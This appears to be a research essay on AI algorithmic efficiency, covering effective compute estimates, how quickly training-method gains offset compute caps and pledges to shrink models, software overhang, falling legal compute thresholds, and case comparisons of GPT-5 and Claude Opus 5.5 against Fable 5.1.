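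**Post-training.** The estimate of 3 times a year covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. Reasoning models came later, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early ones gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Scher's scores include these gains, but his compute figures mostly leave out post-training compute. He thinks this matters little, because post-training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models. He also leaves out the extra inference compute that reasoning requires. Shah thinks it should be counted, which would make the overall saving smaller than the saving in training compute.

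If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, it has no single efficiency factor, and the measured rate of progress depends on the size of the runs and on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all trained with the same method, so there is no innovation from one to the next. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency factor grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs grow. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at 2.

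This may mean that some of the progress researchers have measured over time came from larger training runs. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so methods that work best at scale produced increasingly large gains. Epoch AI finds the argument partly persuasive, but notes that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain that rise, but better data can.

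Sources also disagree about how much compute researchers need to discover improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and calculates that researchers could have developed about half of them on no more than eight H100 chips. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, not later work to confirm that it holds up at scale. The transformer's inventors used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips, but most of its advantage appeared in much larger runs.

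**Data quality.** "Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name, because the usual methods count gains from better training text as gains from better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of it, although he sees signs that new architectures and training methods have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by updating the model and the data separately. They replaced GPT-2's 2019 design with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, and replaced about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to with a far larger collection, filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. The data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it a "naive interpretation" to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

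The size of the data effect is still uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Developers can also choose data that resembles the tasks they want a model to do well on. An estimate based on those tasks will then show faster progress than one based on ordinary text.

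**Distillation.** When a developer distils a small model from a larger one, the usual accounting includes only the small model's compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times depended on the developer having the teacher first. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known capability, but it does not let the leading developer surpass its best model with the same compute.

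The benchmark-linking study excludes distilled models for this reason, as far as public information allows. Scher includes them because developers do use existing models to train new ones. His choice suits a study of catch-up, but his figure therefore partly measures how much other developers gain from the leaders' models.

The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of test, such as using software tools over many steps. Almost no developers trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models look worse on it than on the tests of their time. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training text. These effects make progress look faster than it is. The 2024 study is much less exposed to them because it used loss on ordinary text.

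Several simpler estimates fall near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 study's result alongside Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year and a price-based estimate of about 3 times a year. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the price-based estimate comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and does not measure training efficiency.

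Epoch AI's essay estimates about 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though its author admits that the number might change from day to day. For recent years, 10× seems a reasonable central guess if post-training is included. For pretraining methods alone, 2× to 6× a year is better supported. A rate of 60× is plausible only for catch-up, and is near the high end even there.

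### Effective compute in company safety policies

Developers' safety policies once used effective compute to schedule tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to test each time effective compute rose fourfold during training, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

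Effective compute suited this purpose better than FLOP, because a company that improved its methods would reach the next test even if its training runs stayed the same size. But the interval between tests depends on the efficiency factor. With no growth in physical compute, a fourfold rise in effective compute takes about 15 months if methods improve threefold a year, 7 months at tenfold, and 4 months at sixtyfold. The trigger could also miss gains from post-training, for which companies had even less evidence. The figure in Anthropic's policy was about threefold a year, which Epoch AI describes as an informal estimate without any reasoning behind it.

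Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger and added another for six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their multiples in 2025. OpenAI's revised framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release and to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, while Google DeepMind's promised regular testing without a fixed multiple. Outsiders can more easily tell when these rules apply because releases are public, unlike doublings of effective compute.

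### What an outsider can calculate

An outsider cannot currently calculate the effective compute of a leading closed model with useful precision. Even the physical compute is uncertain, because companies often don't publish it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that official oversight in the EU, the United States and Britain has relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Researchers' estimates also contain errors that matter. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate above 200 times a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models. Reliable public figures for post-training compute are even scarcer.

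The efficiency factor adds much more uncertainty. Suppose a developer truthfully reports 10^26 FLOP for a model that is two years newer than the reference method. If efficiency doubled each year, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency rose fiftyfold each year, it is 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 600 times as much. Both rates lie within Epoch AI's 80% interval. Benchmark scores for the model would narrow this range, but converting them into compute would again require an estimate of how capability rises with compute, such as the one taken from twelve Llama models.

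The developer can measure effective compute better than outsiders can. It can train small models at several sizes with both the reference recipe and the current one, compare their loss on the same held-out text, and extrapolate the two curves to the size of the real run. An auditor with access to the recipes, the data and enough chips could do the same, and outsiders can already attempt it for the few models whose developers publish the recipe, data and training compute. The auditor would have to fix the reference method and the test text in advance, because a company that chose them afterwards could make the same training run look like rapid progress or none.

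## Algorithmic efficiency gains and a fixed compute cap

When a developer cuts its training compute by a factor k, its effective compute falls by the same factor. Better training methods then raise it again. If efficiency grows g times a year, the developer's effective compute t years after the cut is

effective compute = (C / k) × g^t

where C is the effective compute it had before. The old level returns when g^t equals k, so the recovery time in years is

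t = ln k / ln g

For a halving at g = 3, this is 0.69 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The table applies the formula to several published rates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | Recovery from a halving | Recovery from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 11.2 months | 3.1 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1 year |
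| 60× | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |

Algorithmic efficiency gains offset a deep compute cut sooner than its size suggests. A tenfold cut takes only about 3.3 times as long to offset as a halving, and a hundredfold cut takes only twice as long as a tenfold one.

The highest rate measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models, so it probably doesn't apply to a cap that binds every developer. Under such a cap, developers could still learn from existing models, but nobody would train a larger one for them to copy. The rates from 2× to 10× are a better guide to progress beyond today's best models.

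### The gap to an uncapped developer

The recovery time is how long a developer takes to return to its own earlier level of effective compute. An uncapped rival using the same improved methods has effective compute of C × g^t, which is always k times the capped developer's, so the capped developer reaches each level ln k / ln g years later. After a halving at g = 3, it returns to its old level in 7.6 months but stays 7.6 months behind the rival for as long as the cap lasts. To close the gap within a year, it would have to improve its methods sixfold while the rival improved threefold.

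That calculation assumes the rival's training runs stay the same size. If they grow fourfold a year and the cap holds the other developer at half of today's level, the rival uses twice as much training compute at the start, eight times as much after one year and 32 times as much after two. The capped developer would need about 2.9 years at g = 3, or about 1.5 years at g = 60, to reach the effective compute its rival has after one year.

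A pledge to use half of whatever the developer would otherwise have used is much weaker than a fixed ceiling, because the developer's runs still grow in step with its rival's. At g = 3, it stays only about 3.3 months behind. A fixed ceiling, by contrast, becomes a larger operational reduction each year, even though better methods keep raising what the developer can do under it.

### Whether research slows under a cap

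In all these figures, g is assumed to be independent of the cap. But researchers also use compute to find and test better methods, so a cap could slow the progress meant to offset it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that slower growth in a company's chip stock may make it harder to run the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining innovations. He chose methods that Meta and DeepSeek had used over methods that other researchers often cite. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the compute for every model trained and to record the combined speed of the chips.

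Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these are faster ways of computing the same result, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check them. An innovation that takes few operations can still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across the memory of many chips, used chips with a combined speed of about 50 H100s.

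Barnett considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap gives each researcher or company a budget of operations for a period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips each may own and use. He counted the algorithmic innovations whose reported experiments would have fitted under each cap. About half would have fitted under a FLOP cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks the count overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute could run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

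A cap may do more than this, because published papers rarely report the failed experiments that came before a success, and the catalogue leaves out methods that closed companies keep to themselves. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so the transformer counts no more than RMSNorm, a small change to how a network rescales its internal values. A cap that permits half the innovations might therefore preserve most of the efficiency gain or very little of it. It would have permitted the transformer's original experiments, because the eight chips its inventors used had, combined, less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

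Developing new methods is also taking more compute. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew by about 1.3. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then, although they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

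His caps apply to experiments, whereas most pledges limit only final training runs, which use a small share of R&D compute. A company that made such a pledge could even speed up its research by giving the idle chips to its researchers.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A cap on large runs can still hold back progress if the best methods show their value only in those runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two such methods, the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data. They conclude that developers have to keep adding compute to benefit fully from them.

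Small experiments can also mislead developers about how to balance parameters and data. Later work, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, traced the mistaken early advice to favour larger models partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The early advice and the Chinchilla advice give similar results at that scale but diverge in larger runs. A cap that had kept everyone at the smaller scale would therefore have hidden the mistake, although the mistake would also have mattered less.

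Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two equations to show how much this matters. In the usual model, capability is efficiency multiplied by training compute:

capability = A × T

Here a developer can make up for any cut in T by raising A. In an extreme alternative, an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

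Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. If a cap halves T, capability falls to 50 × 50, or 2,500, and no improvement in A can restore it, so the recovery time is infinite. Both this model and the usual formula are idealisations, and evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that real training falls between the two.

Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting cap, developers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Barnett makes a similar point about his own catalogue, which comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Small runs have already improved a great deal. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss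 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

Other evidence on small runs is less encouraging for a capped developer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of only 1.5 times a year for small-scale pretraining, a figure taken from Gundlach and colleagues. At that rate, a developer would need about 20 months to recover from a halving and almost six years to recover from a tenfold cut. A leading developer would still work at nearly the same scale after a halving, so the low rate matters mainly for much deeper cuts.

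### Researchers and experiment compute

If a cap did limit experiments, a company could try to compensate with more or better researchers, who might design each experiment more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. For AI research, this is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the other.

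Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first measured research compute in FLOP and found an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers can readily replace compute. They then measured it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models and found an elasticity of about zero, which implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive as those models grew.

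The data are not enough to determine which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

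The choice between the two models matters less if a cap applies only to training runs. Under the second model, a company that halves the size of its largest runs but leaves research compute alone can run twice as many near-frontier experiments, because each one is half the size. Research would then continue at least as fast as before, although on smaller AI models. The two models' predictions differ sharply only for a cap on research compute, where hiring could make up for much of the loss under the first model but not under the second.

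Even without such a bottleneck, a steady g depends on growing research effort. Each year, efficiency has roughly tripled, while developers' staff has grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort and efficiency have grown at about the same rate. If a cap on research compute and a hiring freeze together held effort constant, progress would slow as new ideas became harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that g starts at 3 and each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage rate of further improvement. Recovery from a halving would then take about 11 months instead of 7.6, and from a tenfold cut about eight years instead of two.

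AI systems could offset some of this slowdown by doing more of the research themselves. But these systems and the experiments both need chips, so a cap on research compute limits both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a developer that runs copies of its best AI model as researchers on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research. The paper leaves out the compute needed for experiments but acknowledges that a shortage of it could be a bottleneck.

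Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate the recent increase at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's own engineers, a figure they think is probably too high. On these numbers, AI assistance softens a slowdown when compute and staff are fixed but doesn't prevent it. They add that the effect is growing.

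Experience with AI agents so far is consistent with this. In a single run on a single task, METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train quickly. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. For future systems, however, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating after AI had automated AI research, even after adjusting for compute bottlenecks.

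### Software overhang

Under a cap, a developer can apply each new method to the runs the cap still permits. If it halts all new runs but continues its research, it accumulates a software overhang of methods it cannot yet use.

If a developer starts no new runs for six months, its methods improve by a factor of about 1.7 at g = 3, or 3.2 at g = 10. The first run after the halt gets the whole gain. If the developer's chip stock has also doubled during the halt, that run can have about 3.5 times (at g = 3) or 6.3 times (at g = 10) the effective compute of the one it replaces. Improvements to post-training or inference efficiency don't build up during the halt, because the developer can apply them to models already in service.

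Besides the risk of a sudden burst when training resumes, Lifland warns that China could steal the unused methods, or that they could spread to other developers in some other way. Developers outside the halt could then use them immediately, while the company that discovered them was still waiting. He concludes that pacing is much more effective when it slows software research than when it only delays training runs. He prefers a limit on the compute that companies use for AI research and development, which an auditor would have to verify.

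How much of the lost time a developer regains after a pause is uncertain. *Cruxes for overhang*, an online essay, considers whether a laboratory that pauses larger training runs will later resume its old rate of growth or catch up to where it would have been, and places the answer "somewhere in the middle". The essay measures overhang in training compute, but the same uncertainty applies to software. If researchers can test ideas well enough in small runs, most of the progress survives the halt. If they need large runs to find out which ideas work, they will accumulate fewer methods during the halt, and more of those methods will fail when the developer finally tries them. Evidence that some gains appear only at scale is therefore also evidence that halting large runs slows research to some extent.

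Slowing research could lead to a burst of rapid capability growth later. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines how fast capabilities would grow once an explosive takeoff begins. In its model, the takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, and shrinking one kind of overhang enlarges others. For instance, if research stops while chip production continues, developers may reach that level with more chips and less refined software, which leaves more room for rapid software gains afterwards. This objection is weaker against a policy that also limits compute.

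### Compute thresholds that have to fall

A fixed legal limit on training compute becomes weaker over time in the same way as a pledge. To keep the permitted effective compute constant, a regulator would have to divide the threshold each year by g, the annual factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years at g = 3, and to 10^22 at g = 10. If a regulator assumed g = 3 when the true rate was 10, permitted effective compute would grow more than threefold a year.

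Existing law has no such schedule. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows officials to update its threshold but sets no formula for doing so automatically. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Their reason is that the threshold selects models for scrutiny, and more models exceed the old figure as training runs grow. But if a ban is meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, its threshold has to fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach that capability.

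In *The Closing Window*, Barnett analyses a ban of this second kind. Governments would prohibit training above a threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let companies keep running existing models. This works only if dangerous models require large clusters and models below the threshold are safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. If models below the threshold become dangerous, governments can lower it for the data centres they monitor, but they have no comparable response once a small group of unmonitored chips is enough to train a dangerous model. In the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics card is enough, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible.

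The formula gives a rough estimate of how long that might take. Suppose the first dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. Efficiency would have to improve 10,000-fold for them to train an equivalent model in a year, which takes about 8 years at g = 3, 4 years at g = 10 and just over 2 years at g = 60. A consumer card that sustains 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s would need a further 80-fold improvement or so, which brings the totals to about 12, 6 and 3 years.

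These dates assume progress continues at the same rate down to very small runs, which the evidence on scale makes doubtful. There may also be a limit to how efficient training can become. Forethought estimates that if the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning. That would cut the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, still ten times what the eight H100s can do in a year. But Forethought thinks gains beyond the efficiency of human learning are plausible, so 10^24 FLOP isn't a firm floor.

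Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. He would restrict work that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to train one model across many small clusters. Inspectors could track the relatively few researchers able to advance the field and interview them regularly about their work. The restrictions would be hard to enforce if researchers moved to uncooperative countries, and governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Once AI systems can do the research, controls on human researchers would achieve much less, and governments would also have to monitor the chips that run those systems.

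## Smaller models with similar capability

Developers already have reasons to make their models smaller. Smaller models are cheaper to serve, so a company with many users saves money by choosing the smallest one that does the job. The methods developers use to make small models capable would also help them keep a pledge to cut model size without losing much capability.

### Fewer parameters and more text

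A developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. The scaling law that treats parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately shows how much more text this takes. The best-known version comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that its published constants fit the study's own results badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper then rounded the numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues read the results of 240 training runs off a chart in the original paper and fitted the equation again:

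loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 1.974. Halving the parameters raises the parameter term by a factor of 2^0.3478, to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the developer has to lower the data term by the same amount, to 0.0530. That takes 2.6 times as much text, so training compute rises by a factor of 2.6 / 2, or 1.3.

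| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^10 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

A pledge to halve model size could therefore raise training compute by 30%, and one to quarter it could raise compute fivefold. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text brings the loss back to 1.974, because the parameter term alone is larger than the original model's parameter and data terms combined.

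The extra training can still reduce total compute, because the 35-billion-parameter model uses 7 × 10^10 fewer operations for every token it serves. These savings exceed the additional training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If the developer instead doubles the training text, training compute stays the same and the loss rises by about 0.3%, which matches the loss of a well-balanced model trained with about a sixth less compute.

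The result depends on the corrected constants. With the original ones, the half-sized model would need only 1.8 times the text and 8% less training compute than the large one, so a size cut would also appear to save training compute. The corrected constants are more credible because they put the best balance near 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla team used for its own model, while the original constants put it near 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the Chinchilla study's advice on how to balance parameters and data. But the Chinchilla study's largest models had about 16 billion parameters, and its longest runs used 500 billion tokens. The example extends the equation well beyond that range, and the figures for quartering the model are especially uncertain.

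### Distillation, pruning and lower precision

Developers can also use a large model they have already trained to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. They can have the large model generate answers and train the smaller model on them as ordinary text. If they have access to the large model's internal probabilities, they can instead train the smaller model to match the probability the large model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens were nearly right.

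Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least to its predictions. The developer estimates the contribution of each weight, or of each larger block such as a layer, deletes the least useful ones, and usually trains the rest a little more to recover lost performance. Deleting whole blocks reduces memory use and computation per token. If the deleted weights are scattered, the parameter count falls but the model may not run faster, because many chips still multiply by the zeros that replace them.

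Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, using fewer bits for each parameter without changing the number of parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The model usually becomes cheaper to serve, because chips spend much of their time moving weights out of memory. The rounding introduces small errors, which grow as the number of bits falls.

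*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with their pruned or distilled versions and found that the smaller version usually had less capability per parameter than the original. Compression can still make commercial sense, since benchmark scores tend to fall much more slowly than size does. But the finding suggests that developers can often get a better model of a given size by training it thoroughly than by compressing a larger one.

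### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, a small part of the network called the router picks a few blocks, the "experts", to process each token. This lowers the number of active parameters but not the total, which often rises. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, even if only 40 billion are active.

*How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online essay, informally estimates that two Chinese models of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have 37 billion and 30 billion active parameters respectively, and that both were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is at least 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The essay estimates that their design roughly doubled their effective compute. A developer could therefore keep a pledge to cut active parameters and still end up with a larger model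 than before by adding experts.

| Method | What falls | What does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | Total and active parameters, memory, serving cost | Training compute, which can rise |
| Distillation | The student's parameters, memory and serving cost | The compute used to train the teacher |
| Mixture of experts | Active parameters, operations per token | Total parameters, memory |
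| Pruning | Parameters, usually memory, sometimes serving cost | The compute used to train the original |
| Lower precision | Memory, usually serving cost | Parameters, training compute already used |

### Capability per parameter over time

Xiao and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, measured how quickly developers have learnt to get more capability from fewer parameters. They trained six small reference models and used them, with results from larger open models, to estimate how test scores rise with size. They then calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to match the score of each of 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. An open model's "capability density" is that number divided by its actual parameter count.

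The highest capability per parameter on record doubled about every 3.3 months between 2023 and late 2024. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral-7B's release. If that rate still held, and held for the largest models, a developer could make up for halving a model's size in about 3.3 months and for cutting it tenfold in about 11.

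But density can rise without a better training method. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens, however much text the real model used, so longer training raises a model's density. In the worked example, the 35-billion-parameter model has the same loss as the 70-billion-parameter model and therefore about twice the density, although the developer trained it with the same method and 30% more compute. The trend is good evidence that a size cap quickly loses its effect when training compute is unlimited. If a pledge capped both size and training compute, it would probably lose its effect more slowly.

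### What small models lose

A model can apply a general method of reasoning to many problems, but it can't work out the year a particular sports club was founded. If any of 500 years is possible, the answer takes about 9 bits of information, and the model has to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier estimates that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Halving the parameters therefore halves the number of facts the model has room for.

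Li, a researcher at the company Pine AI, tested models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones scored no higher for their size than older ones. The improvement per month was about a tenth of what the density trend predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did, so adding experts seems to add capacity to store facts even when the computation per token stays the same.

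Moderate cuts in model size reduce accuracy gradually. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, so each halving lowers it by roughly the same number of percentage points, mostly on obscure questions. A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy by letting the model search for facts it can't recall. Li cites a study in which looking up facts worked for less popular subjects, where the models failed to answer from memory.

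How well small models handle rare tasks is less clear. Most benchmarks test common tasks, so a small model could match a large one on average and still fail more often on unusual problems or oddly worded versions of familiar ones. This risk is probably higher after distillation or pruning with a narrow set of examples, because the developer has checked and repaired only the abilities those examples use. Results on rare tasks and deliberately altered questions, in addition to an average score, would strengthen a claim that a small model matches a large one.

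### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A smaller model can be better for customers than a larger one. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then built GPT-5, which was, according to Epoch AI, a smaller model with much more post-training.

Epoch AI attributes the choice to a change in the returns on pretraining and post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, and scaling up post-training became at least as useful as scaling up pretraining by the same factor. In Epoch AI's illustration of the tenfold saving, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could match one that cost $200 million to pretrain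 and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5. But a larger model takes more time and compute to run through practice tasks, the methods needed a lot of testing, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. GPT-5 therefore outperformed a GPT-4.5 that had not been fully post-trained, which is weak evidence of how a fully post-trained version would have performed. GPT-5's smaller training run also didn't mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI, relying on press projections, estimates OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

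A saving of this kind is also hard to repeat. While post-training was only 1% of the total, a developer could triple it and barely increase overall training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training roughly doubles total training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. A company that pledges to shrink its models has much more room to compensate just after a method like this appears than after it has already exploited the method.

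### Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the new model matches Claude Fable 5.1, the company's previous flagship for the general public, "on most work". Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,735 on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, according to Anthropic figures reported in Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*.

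Opus 5.5 also costs 60% less per token than Fable 5.1. Its price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026), compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's headline saving of 40% is relative to Opus 5.5's predecessor, Opus 5, on typical workloads, and comes partly from using fewer tokens to finish a task.

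An independent test of factual recall gave a similar result. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and Opus 5.5 answered 66%. Opus 5.5 did slightly better on the net score, 48 to 46, which subtracts wrong answers but not refusals. The previous pair were further apart on an earlier version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, where Fable 5 scored 65% and Opus 5 scored 61%.

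None of this shows that Opus 5.5 is a smaller model. Closed developers rarely publish parameter counts, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic didn't disclose the size or architecture of Opus 5. If factual recall tracks total parameters, as Li found, the close recall scores are weak evidence that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are similar in total size. The evidence is weak because Li's method estimates size only to within a factor of about three in either direction, and because training data and refusals also affect the scores.

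Price is an even worse guide to model size. Franzen's price table shows that DeepSeek charges twice as much for the same model at peak hours, and that Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut prices on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and credited better caching and inference. An economist quoted there says the two companies are in a price war, so some of the cuts may reflect lower profit margins.

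The price per token doesn't determine what a task costs. Opus 5 was half the price of Fable 5 per token, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives average costs per task of $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5, a saving of 26%. In *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) compared Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a small test. Opus 5 was cheaper per output token but cost 21% to 80% more for the same work, because it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

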